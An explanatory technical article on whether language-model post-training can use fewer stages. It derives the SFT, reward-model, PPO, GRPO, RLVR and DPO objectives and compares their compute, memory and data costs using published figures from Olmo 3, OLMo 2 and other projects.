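# Simpler post-training for language models: can fewer training stages match the full pipeline?

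## The standard training stages and the ways to shorten them

A large language model learns in two broad phases. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills, such as answering questions, declining some requests or working through a mathematics problem. Developers usually split post-training into stages. Each stage is a separate training run with its own data and objective, and starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the previous run.

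The classic sequence is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training a reward model on human preferences, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Since 2023, researchers have tried to shorten it by dropping the reward model, dropping reinforcement learning, skipping supervised fine-tuning, combining two stages, or copying the behaviour of a stronger model that had already gone through the whole sequence. Meanwhile, large developers have made their own pipelines longer. Whether a short sequence can match a long one depends on what each stage contributes and on what counts as leaving a stage out.

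### What a base model lacks

A base model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since a list of quiz questions is an ordinary kind of document. A post-trained model answers that the capital is Paris. The base model often already contains the knowledge needed to answer. Given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with text about Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

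*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reports the same habit in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog in ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story requests in French. When asked the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it returned four multiple-choice options, though it gave a real answer to that prompt about half the time.

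Putting a few worked examples before the instruction closes part of the gap between a pretrained model and a post-trained one. In OpenAI's tests, human raters preferred the post-trained model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with such examples in 71%. The remaining gap is not surprising, because the next-token objective has no term for whether a continuation is helpful, true or safe.

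### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models in three steps, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. OpenAI later trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. Researchers still describe newer methods by how they differ from these three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. The input was about 13,000 prompts, some by the contractors and some from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, each with an example answer that a contractor had written. Training minimises

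$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of that answer. The model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which is called a "policy" in reinforcement learning. The loss is the same as in pretraining except that it excludes prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not user questions.

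SFT produces a model that reliably answers. Its weakness is that the training data contains one good response per prompt and no bad ones. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that imitation suffers from distribution shift. During training the model continues an expert's text, but in use it continues its own, and small errors can lead to situations that no demonstration covered.

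The second step trained the reward model, a separate network that gives a response a score. The input was 33,000 prompts. For each one the contractors ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. To turn pairs into scores the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores:

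$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The weights $\phi$ of the reward model minimise the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

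OpenAI built the reward model from an SFT model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. When tested on rankings from contractors whose data it had not been trained on, the reward model predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

In the third step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense, the input was 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

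$$\max_\theta \;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training without the KL penalty can push the policy towards badly written text that still gets a high reward, a failure known as over-optimisation. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

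This step used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. PPO weights each update by an "advantage", which measures how much better a response turned out than expected. A value model, trained alongside the policy, provides the expectation. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, so that one batch of responses cannot move the policy very far. The step therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

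Human raters preferred the output of each training step to that of the step before, and they preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by adding the ordinary pretraining loss, computed on pretraining text, to the PPO objective, so the last stage of the classic recipe already ran two kinds of training at once.

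### Offline and online training, checked answers and GRPO

SFT and PPO differ in their loss and in where the responses come from. SFT is usually offline, meaning it uses responses collected beforehand, while PPO is online and uses responses the current policy has just written, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explains why the difference grows during a run. Early on, the policy still resembles the model it started from, so old and fresh samples look alike. Later they diverge, and only fresh samples show the policy's current mistakes.

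*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes who wrote the training data from whether it is collected during training. For *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) collected responses from their own SFT checkpoint and from other models, then labelled preferences among them. The training was offline because this dataset was fixed before it began, even though part of the data came from the model being trained. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop.

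*Tülu 3* also gave a name to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the RLHF objective above, with a program $v$ in place of the learned reward model:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and used roughly 30,000 prompts. These were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. The researchers left out the reward model's scores because adding them to the program's reward made the results noisier. The method works only for tasks where a program can check the response, which rules out tasks such as writing a condolence letter.

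Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes a different part, the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to a problem, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rest of the method is close to PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty is added directly to the loss instead of the reward.

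GRPO and RLVR are easy to confuse because they are often used together, but each can be used without the other. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, which scored 64 responses per question. *Tülu 3* used RLVR with PPO, and programs checked the responses. Today RLVR usually means GRPO with a verifier that returns 1 or 0, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

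*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, the formula gives each one an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt apart from the KL term. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

Papers on shorter post-training use "simple" to mean at least three things. A method may have fewer stages, meaning fewer separate training runs done in sequence. It may keep fewer models in memory during a run. Or, within each stage, it may need fewer settings to tune, fewer special cases in the code, and fewer small corrections to keep the run stable. A method can be simple in one of these ways but not the others.

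| Training after SFT | Separate runs after SFT | Models involved while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | reward model, then policy | policy, reference, reward, value |
| GRPO with a reward model | reward model, then policy | policy, reference, reward |
| PPO with a checking program | policy | policy, reference, value |
| GRPO with a checking program | policy | policy, reference |
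| DPO | policy | policy, reference |

Replacing PPO with GRPO removes the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. This saves memory but doesn't remove a training stage, because the developer still runs SFT first and still needs something to score the responses. RLVR can even accompany a longer pipeline, as in *Tülu 3*, which added it as an extra stage after SFT and DPO.

Adjustments are harder to count, and method diagrams rarely show them. For their PPO runs, Lambert and colleagues switched off dropout (the random silencing of parts of a network during training), subtracted 10 points from any response that hit the length limit before finishing, rescaled the advantages, reshuffled the prompts between passes and tried a range of values for $\beta$. Dropping a component can also require new adjustments. GRPO has one model fewer than PPO, but *Rewarding the Unlikely* works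 around GRPO's blind spot by adding a buffer that collects responses with nonzero advantage and delays each update until enough of them have arrived.

### Removed, merged or moved

Counting stages is hard because, when a paper reports good results with a stage missing, any of three things may have happened to that stage.

A training stage can be removed entirely. For example, a developer removes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training a base model with reinforcement learning against a checking program, without any demonstrations. Partial removals are also common. *Tülu 3* took the reward model out of the objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but PPO still needed a value model. The runs went best when that value model started from the weights of a reward model, so they still depended on collecting preference pairs and training on them.

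Another way to shorten the pipeline is to merge stages. *SRFT* (2025) adds the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss and trains on the sum in a single run. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pretraining. It rewrites a form of reinforcement learning as next-token training on the model's own correct answers, so that web text, demonstrations and rollouts can all share one loss. Staged training is then the special case in which the data mixture contains one source at a time. Merging removes the handover between checkpoints and the need to decide when to stop one stage and begin the next, but it still requires the demonstrations and the checking program.

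The third possibility, which causes most of the confusion, is that the stage has moved somewhere the count does not cover, often into the starting checkpoint. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model to turn word problems into a form that an optimisation program can solve. The "GRPO only" run raises average accuracy from 9.1% to 23.5%. But the "base model" in that comparison is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer, Alibaba, had already post-trained to follow instructions. The run omitted only the task-specific SFT, so its result is little evidence of what GRPO would do with a true base model.

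Two reinforcement learning runs with identical code and the same number of stages can face very different problems if they start from different models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) measures success rates before any reinforcement learning takes place. The base version of Qwen2-7B began at 3.5%, and a version with favourable supervised fine-tuning began at 28.8%. If all prompts were equally hard and GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, only about one group in four would contain a correct response to learn from at 3.5%, compared with more than nine in ten at 28.8%. Fine-tuning can also hurt, as another fine-tuned version in the same experiment hardly ever produced the target.

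InstructGPT has some of this leakage between stages. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score, so their SFT baseline had already benefited from the next stage's preference data.

Extra training stages can also be hidden in the training data. Under their comparison of 70-billion-parameter models, Lambert and colleagues note that Nemotron started from an Instruct checkpoint while the others started from base models. Such a note is enough to disclose the starting checkpoint, but the source of the training answers is easier to overlook. In *Tülu 3*'s own SFT data, GPT-4o wrote many of the mathematics solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs, and both models had been through full post-training pipelines. A developer who fine-tunes a base model on such answers and stops there has run one stage, but the answers carry over some of what OpenAI and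 Anthropic gained from several.

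## What each stage costs in computing, memory and development work

How much a developer saves by leaving out a stage depends heavily on the stage. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured this for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that first writes out a long chain of reasoning.

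The Think and Instruct models start from the same base model and the same SFT run on reasoning examples. The Think model then goes straight to DPO and RLVR, while the Instruct model first goes through a second round of SFT on ordinary instructions.

### The final training runs of Olmo 3

The table gives the GPU-hours and energy used in the stages that the two 32B models do not share. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100. The energy figures include an allowance for cooling and the rest of the data centre.

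| Stage (32B models) | Think: GPU-hours | Think: MWh | Instruct: GPU-hours | Instruct: MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction SFT | none | none | 647 | 0.9 |
| DPO | 661 | 0.5 | 775 | 0.4 |
| RLVR: generating rollouts | 68,500 | 85.8 | 2,853 | 3.6 |
| RLVR: updating the weights | 27,400 | 12.1 | 2,853 | 0.8 |
| Total | 96,561 | 98.5 | 7,128 | 5.7 |

DPO used about the same amount of compute for the Think and Instruct models. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all the difference between them. It took 145 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for the Think model and about seven times as many for the Instruct model. The Think model's own stages used 17 times as much energy as the Instruct model's. The Think model's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and its training ran for more steps. The Think run trained on about 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million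 for Instruct.

The 17-fold figure leaves out the SFT stage on reasoning examples, because both models started from it. At 32B, that stage took 18,070 GPU-hours across two runs at different learning rates, whose weights the developers then merged. If the whole stage is counted toward each model, the energy gap falls to about fourfold. Someone who wants only the Instruct model would still have to run that stage or do without the gains in mathematics and code that it brought.

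Generating rollouts used 87% of the energy in the Think model's own stages. A model generates a response one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas a training update can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Morrison and colleagues ran the two jobs on separate groups of GPUs, and those that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for new rollouts. For the 32B Think model, that was about 20,000 idle GPU-hours, roughly 30 times the GPU-hours its DPO run used.

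The idle time remained even though the system ran generation and training at the same time and loaded new weights while responses were still being written. It also filled each free slot with a new response as soon as a short one finished, which avoided an estimated 54% waste. A few very long responses near the token limit still caused delays, and adding more GPUs for generation did not fully solve the problem.

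This limits what a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm can save. For example, replacing PPO with GRPO removes the value model, but the policy still has to generate just as much text. Weight updates used only 12% of the energy in the Think run, so even an algorithm that eliminated them would have saved no more than that. Larger savings have to come from using fewer or shorter rollouts, or from avoiding rollouts altogether by fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers.

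### Development and the saving from deleting a stage

Final runs take up a small part of the total computing time. Before each one, developers try out data mixtures and settings, and some attempts fail. Morrison and colleagues included the hours spent on this earlier work, but they give a combined total for both model sizes and both versions.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs only | Share spent on development |
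|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

(Mid-training is a shorter continuation of pretraining on selected data.)

Removing DPO from this project, including its experiments, would have saved 0.8% of all GPU-hours. Removing reinforcement learning would have saved 17%, but lost the benchmark gains it brought over the DPO checkpoint. Both figures assume that the other stages would have stayed the same, which is doubtful for DPO in particular because reinforcement learning started from the DPO checkpoint. If reinforcement learning had taken 5% longer without DPO, the 0.8% saving would have disappeared.

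A developer who downloads a base model only has to run post-training. Reinforcement learning took 79% of Olmo 3's 1.78 million post-training GPU-hours, while SFT took 17% and DPO took 4%.

Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. An earlier study by Morrison and others put the share at about half for a pipeline that consisted mainly of pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, because each stage has its own data, settings and design choices, which the developer has to test before committing to a final run. By their count, a project that only pretrains a model has one major cycle of experiments, and Olmo 3 had at least six.

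Their numbers only partly support this. Development would still have been 79% of the total without any of the post-training stages. Mid-training accounts for much of that, which fits the argument because it is an added stage. But pretraining alone had a development share of 68.5%, well above the earlier share of half, and extra stages cannot explain that. Post-training made up about a quarter of all development hours.

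Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs take 10–23% of research and development computing at three large AI companies. Olmo 3's 18% is within that range. This suggests that heavy experimentation is normal, but company-wide spending includes research unconnected with any particular model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the number of stages.

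For anyone simplifying a pipeline, the ratio of compute used in experiments to compute used in final runs matters more than the total. Each GPU-hour of final DPO training came with about 34 GPU-hours of experiments, and each GPU-hour of final reinforcement learning with about 11. A stage that appears to need little compute in a published recipe can therefore need much more to develop. Reusing the recipe's settings avoids much of this extra compute, if they also work for the new model and data.

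A simpler algorithm does not necessarily need less experimentation. DPO has one of the simplest training loops in the pipeline, but it had the highest development share of any post-training stage. Each run took little compute, so the developers could try many versions. GPU-hours also leave out engineers' time, which may be scarcer than compute in a small team.

### The cost of synthetic data

The 8.34 million GPU-hours do not include producing training data. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used another 4.87 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD processors, to generate examples for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for RLVR. The filter discarded prompts that the model already answered correctly too often to learn much from.

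One of these processors does less computation in an hour than an H100, so the two totals cannot simply be added. Energy is easier to compare. Under Morrison and colleagues' assumptions about power draw and overheads, data generation used about 2.0 GWh. All the final training runs, including pretraining, used 1.95 GWh, of which post-training used only about 0.15 GWh.

A recipe of "just SFT" or "just DPO" can therefore need little computing for training but a lot for preparing the data. Someone who downloads a finished dataset avoids that preparation, but only because someone else has already done it. When the answers come from a commercial model, as some of *Tülu 3*'s did, the developer pays for them by the token.

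AI laboratories also have to buy some of their data. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese-language summary of a conversation with analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the analysts' estimate that laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year. A single high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning can cost more than $10,000. Removing a reinforcement learning stage would save the money spent on its tasks as well as the GPU-hours.

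### Smaller projects and an earlier Olmo

OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family, was also trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, but without long chains of reasoning. In *MSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each stage from the published settings. They wanted to show that SFT uses little enough compute for developers to devote more to it.

| Stage | OLMo 2 7B: operations | OLMo 2 32B: operations |
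|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| SFT | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| DPO | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| RLVR | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training as a share of the total | 0.5% | 0.3% |

SFT and DPO each account for a negligible share of the total compute. The RLVR figures are probably too low. For the 7B model, Koh and colleagues assume one weight update for every 32 responses but count the computation for learning from only one of them. Counting all 32 would raise post-training to about 1.8% of the total, which is still small.

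In the final runs of Olmo 3's 32B Think model, by comparison, post-training took about 9% of the GPU-hours. Part of the difference arises because GPU-hours include time that GPUs spend waiting for rollouts without doing arithmetic. Most of the rest probably comes from the much longer responses.

Small teams usually start from a model that someone else has paid to pretrain. For example, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models to reason and answer in Cantonese in *CantoneseLLM v2*. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion but uses about 3 billion for each token.

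| Stage | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (TPU-hours) | 103 | 199 |
| Merging in a "chat vector" | 0 | 0 |
| SFT (GPU-hours) | 47 | 107 |
| DPO (GPU-hours) | 14 | 115 |
| RLVR (GPU-hours) | 441 | 1,256 |

(TPUs are Google's own AI processors, so the first row is in a different unit from the others.)

RLVR took 88% of the GPU-hours for the smaller model and 85% for the larger. On a server with eight GPUs, the 8B model's DPO run would take under two hours and its RLVR run a little over two days. A small company or a university group could therefore run even the most compute-intensive stage when the model is small and the goal is narrow.

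The zero in the second row comes from arithmetic on weights. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the weights of Alibaba's base model from those of its post-trained version, and added the difference to their own Cantonese model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{Cantonese}} + (\theta_{\text{post-trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The merged model could follow instructions without any further training. The team spent nothing on this ability because Alibaba had already paid for the post-training that produced the difference. However, the merged 8B model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, when the team wanted it to reason in Cantonese. The later stages were partly an attempt to change that.

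### Post-training at the largest developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are thought to use a far larger share of their computing for post-training. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed a chart in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of the two companies' combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

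These are estimates from outside the companies, and the later quarters are projections. Lambert took the chart from the news site OfficeChai, which credits SemiAnalysis. The chart may come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells, which estimates the computing needs of AI developers.

There is little to check the estimate against. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve users. That is consistent with training of all kinds taking somewhat more than half of the total, but it does not show how much of the training was post-training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at the data supplier Scale AI as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than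 a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one supplier's orders, but they point in the same direction as the estimate.

A large rise is plausible because rollouts now include long tasks with many turns. Lambert shows Microsoft data on a million rollouts from one day of training. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering task, in which the model runs commands and reads the results, took 93 minutes and 249 turns. When no program can check the work, another language model often has to grade it, which also uses computing.

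All post-training, including experiments, took 21% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. If the estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI is even roughly right, the Olmo 3 figures understate how much these companies could save with a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Dropping a stage like DPO would save an even smaller share of their total.

### Memory

GPU-hours determine how long training takes and what it costs, while memory determines whether it can run on the developer's hardware. A model being trained needs much more memory than a frozen one. With common settings, each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimiser. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight.

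For a model with 7 billion parameters this comes to 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. PPO trains two of its four models, the policy and the value model. If all four are the same size, the total is

$$2 \times 112 + 2 \times 14 = 252 \text{ GB}$$

The same sum for other methods gives:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, value | reference, reward | 252 GB |
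| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| Preference loss without a reference model | policy | none | 112 GB |

SFT also needs 112 GB. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) links DPO's better computational efficiency to its lack of an explicit reward model. But the reward model accounts for little of the memory saving. DPO needs 126 GB less than PPO, and 112 GB of that comes from having no value model.

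Removing the reference model saves another 14 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so by this count PPO needs at least four H100s, and DPO needs two with or without the reference model.

Real runs need more memory than the table shows, because it leaves out activations, the intermediate results a model stores while it processes text. These grow with the length of the responses and the number processed at once. Online methods also need memory for generation, including a cache of intermediate results for every token written so far. Lambert gives the growth of this cache as one reason long rollouts need a lot of computing resources.

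Because DPO trains offline, a developer can run the reference model over its dataset once, save the probabilities and unload the model before training begins. DPO then needs the same 112 GB as SFT. With PPO or GRPO, a developer who uses a KL penalty has to keep the reference model available throughout the run to score each new rollout.

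## Direct preference optimization: training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the last two stages of the classic sequence, reward-model training and reinforcement learning, with one run of supervised training on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the same objective that RLHF maximises. Under certain assumptions, the two methods have the same best policy. Real training runs break some of those assumptions, which helps explain DPO's best-known problem, that the responses people preferred can become less likely during training.

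### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy that maximises this sum has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

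The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, if response A's reward is 0.1 higher than response B's, the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes

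$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not use it directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means adding up every response the model could write. RLHF gets around this by moving towards $\pi^*$ gradually, with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

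$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

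The last step is to take the negative logarithm, as in the reward-model loss, and to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

For each preference pair, DPO needs only the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model. The policy generates no responses during training. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$, called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. DPO therefore combines reward-model training and policy training into one stage. It still needs the preference pairs, and it normally starts from an SFT model. Where no suitable SFT model existed, Rafailov and colleagues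 made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The gradient of the loss shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weighting factor scales the update. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair badly wrong, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. In the 2023 experiments, a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

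### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO gained the most reward at every level of divergence. It even did better than a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

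The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

The third task, single-turn dialogue, provides less evidence about reinforcement learning because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform an ordinary base model. As a substitute, they generated 128 responses to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method, which needs far more computation to answer each question.

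The original DPO experiments involved almost no tuning of $\beta$, which was 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. This supported the case for DPO as a simple method, but the models were small and PPO's results depend heavily on its implementation. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which online training often did better than offline methods such as DPO.

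### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation guarantees the same optimum under four conditions:

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The reference model gives every response a probability above zero.
3. The policy can represent $\pi^*$ exactly.
4. The data determine the reward differences between all responses, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Classic RLHF makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption as DPO when it trains its reward model. The condition on the reference model holds automatically because language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero. The other two conditions fail in practice.

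A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The data compare the first and second responses twice, with opposite results, and never include the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, even one that gives each of them 1% and the unseen third response 98%.

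DPO can also overfit when each pair has only one label, as is usual. The observed preference for the chosen response is then 100%, and Bradley–Terry gives 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. The loss can therefore keep falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. A separate reward model can overfit the same labels, but during reinforcement learning the KL penalty applies to the responses that the policy generates. In DPO, $\beta$ has an effect only through the pairs in the dataset.

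Hu and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose the reference model already reflects human preferences perfectly on some prompts and poorly on others. A DPO-type loss cannot improve the model on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones, because the loss pushes the policy away from the reference model everywhere. RLHF shares some of this drawback, since by the formula for $\pi^*$ its optimum also differs from the reference model wherever responses to a prompt have different rewards.

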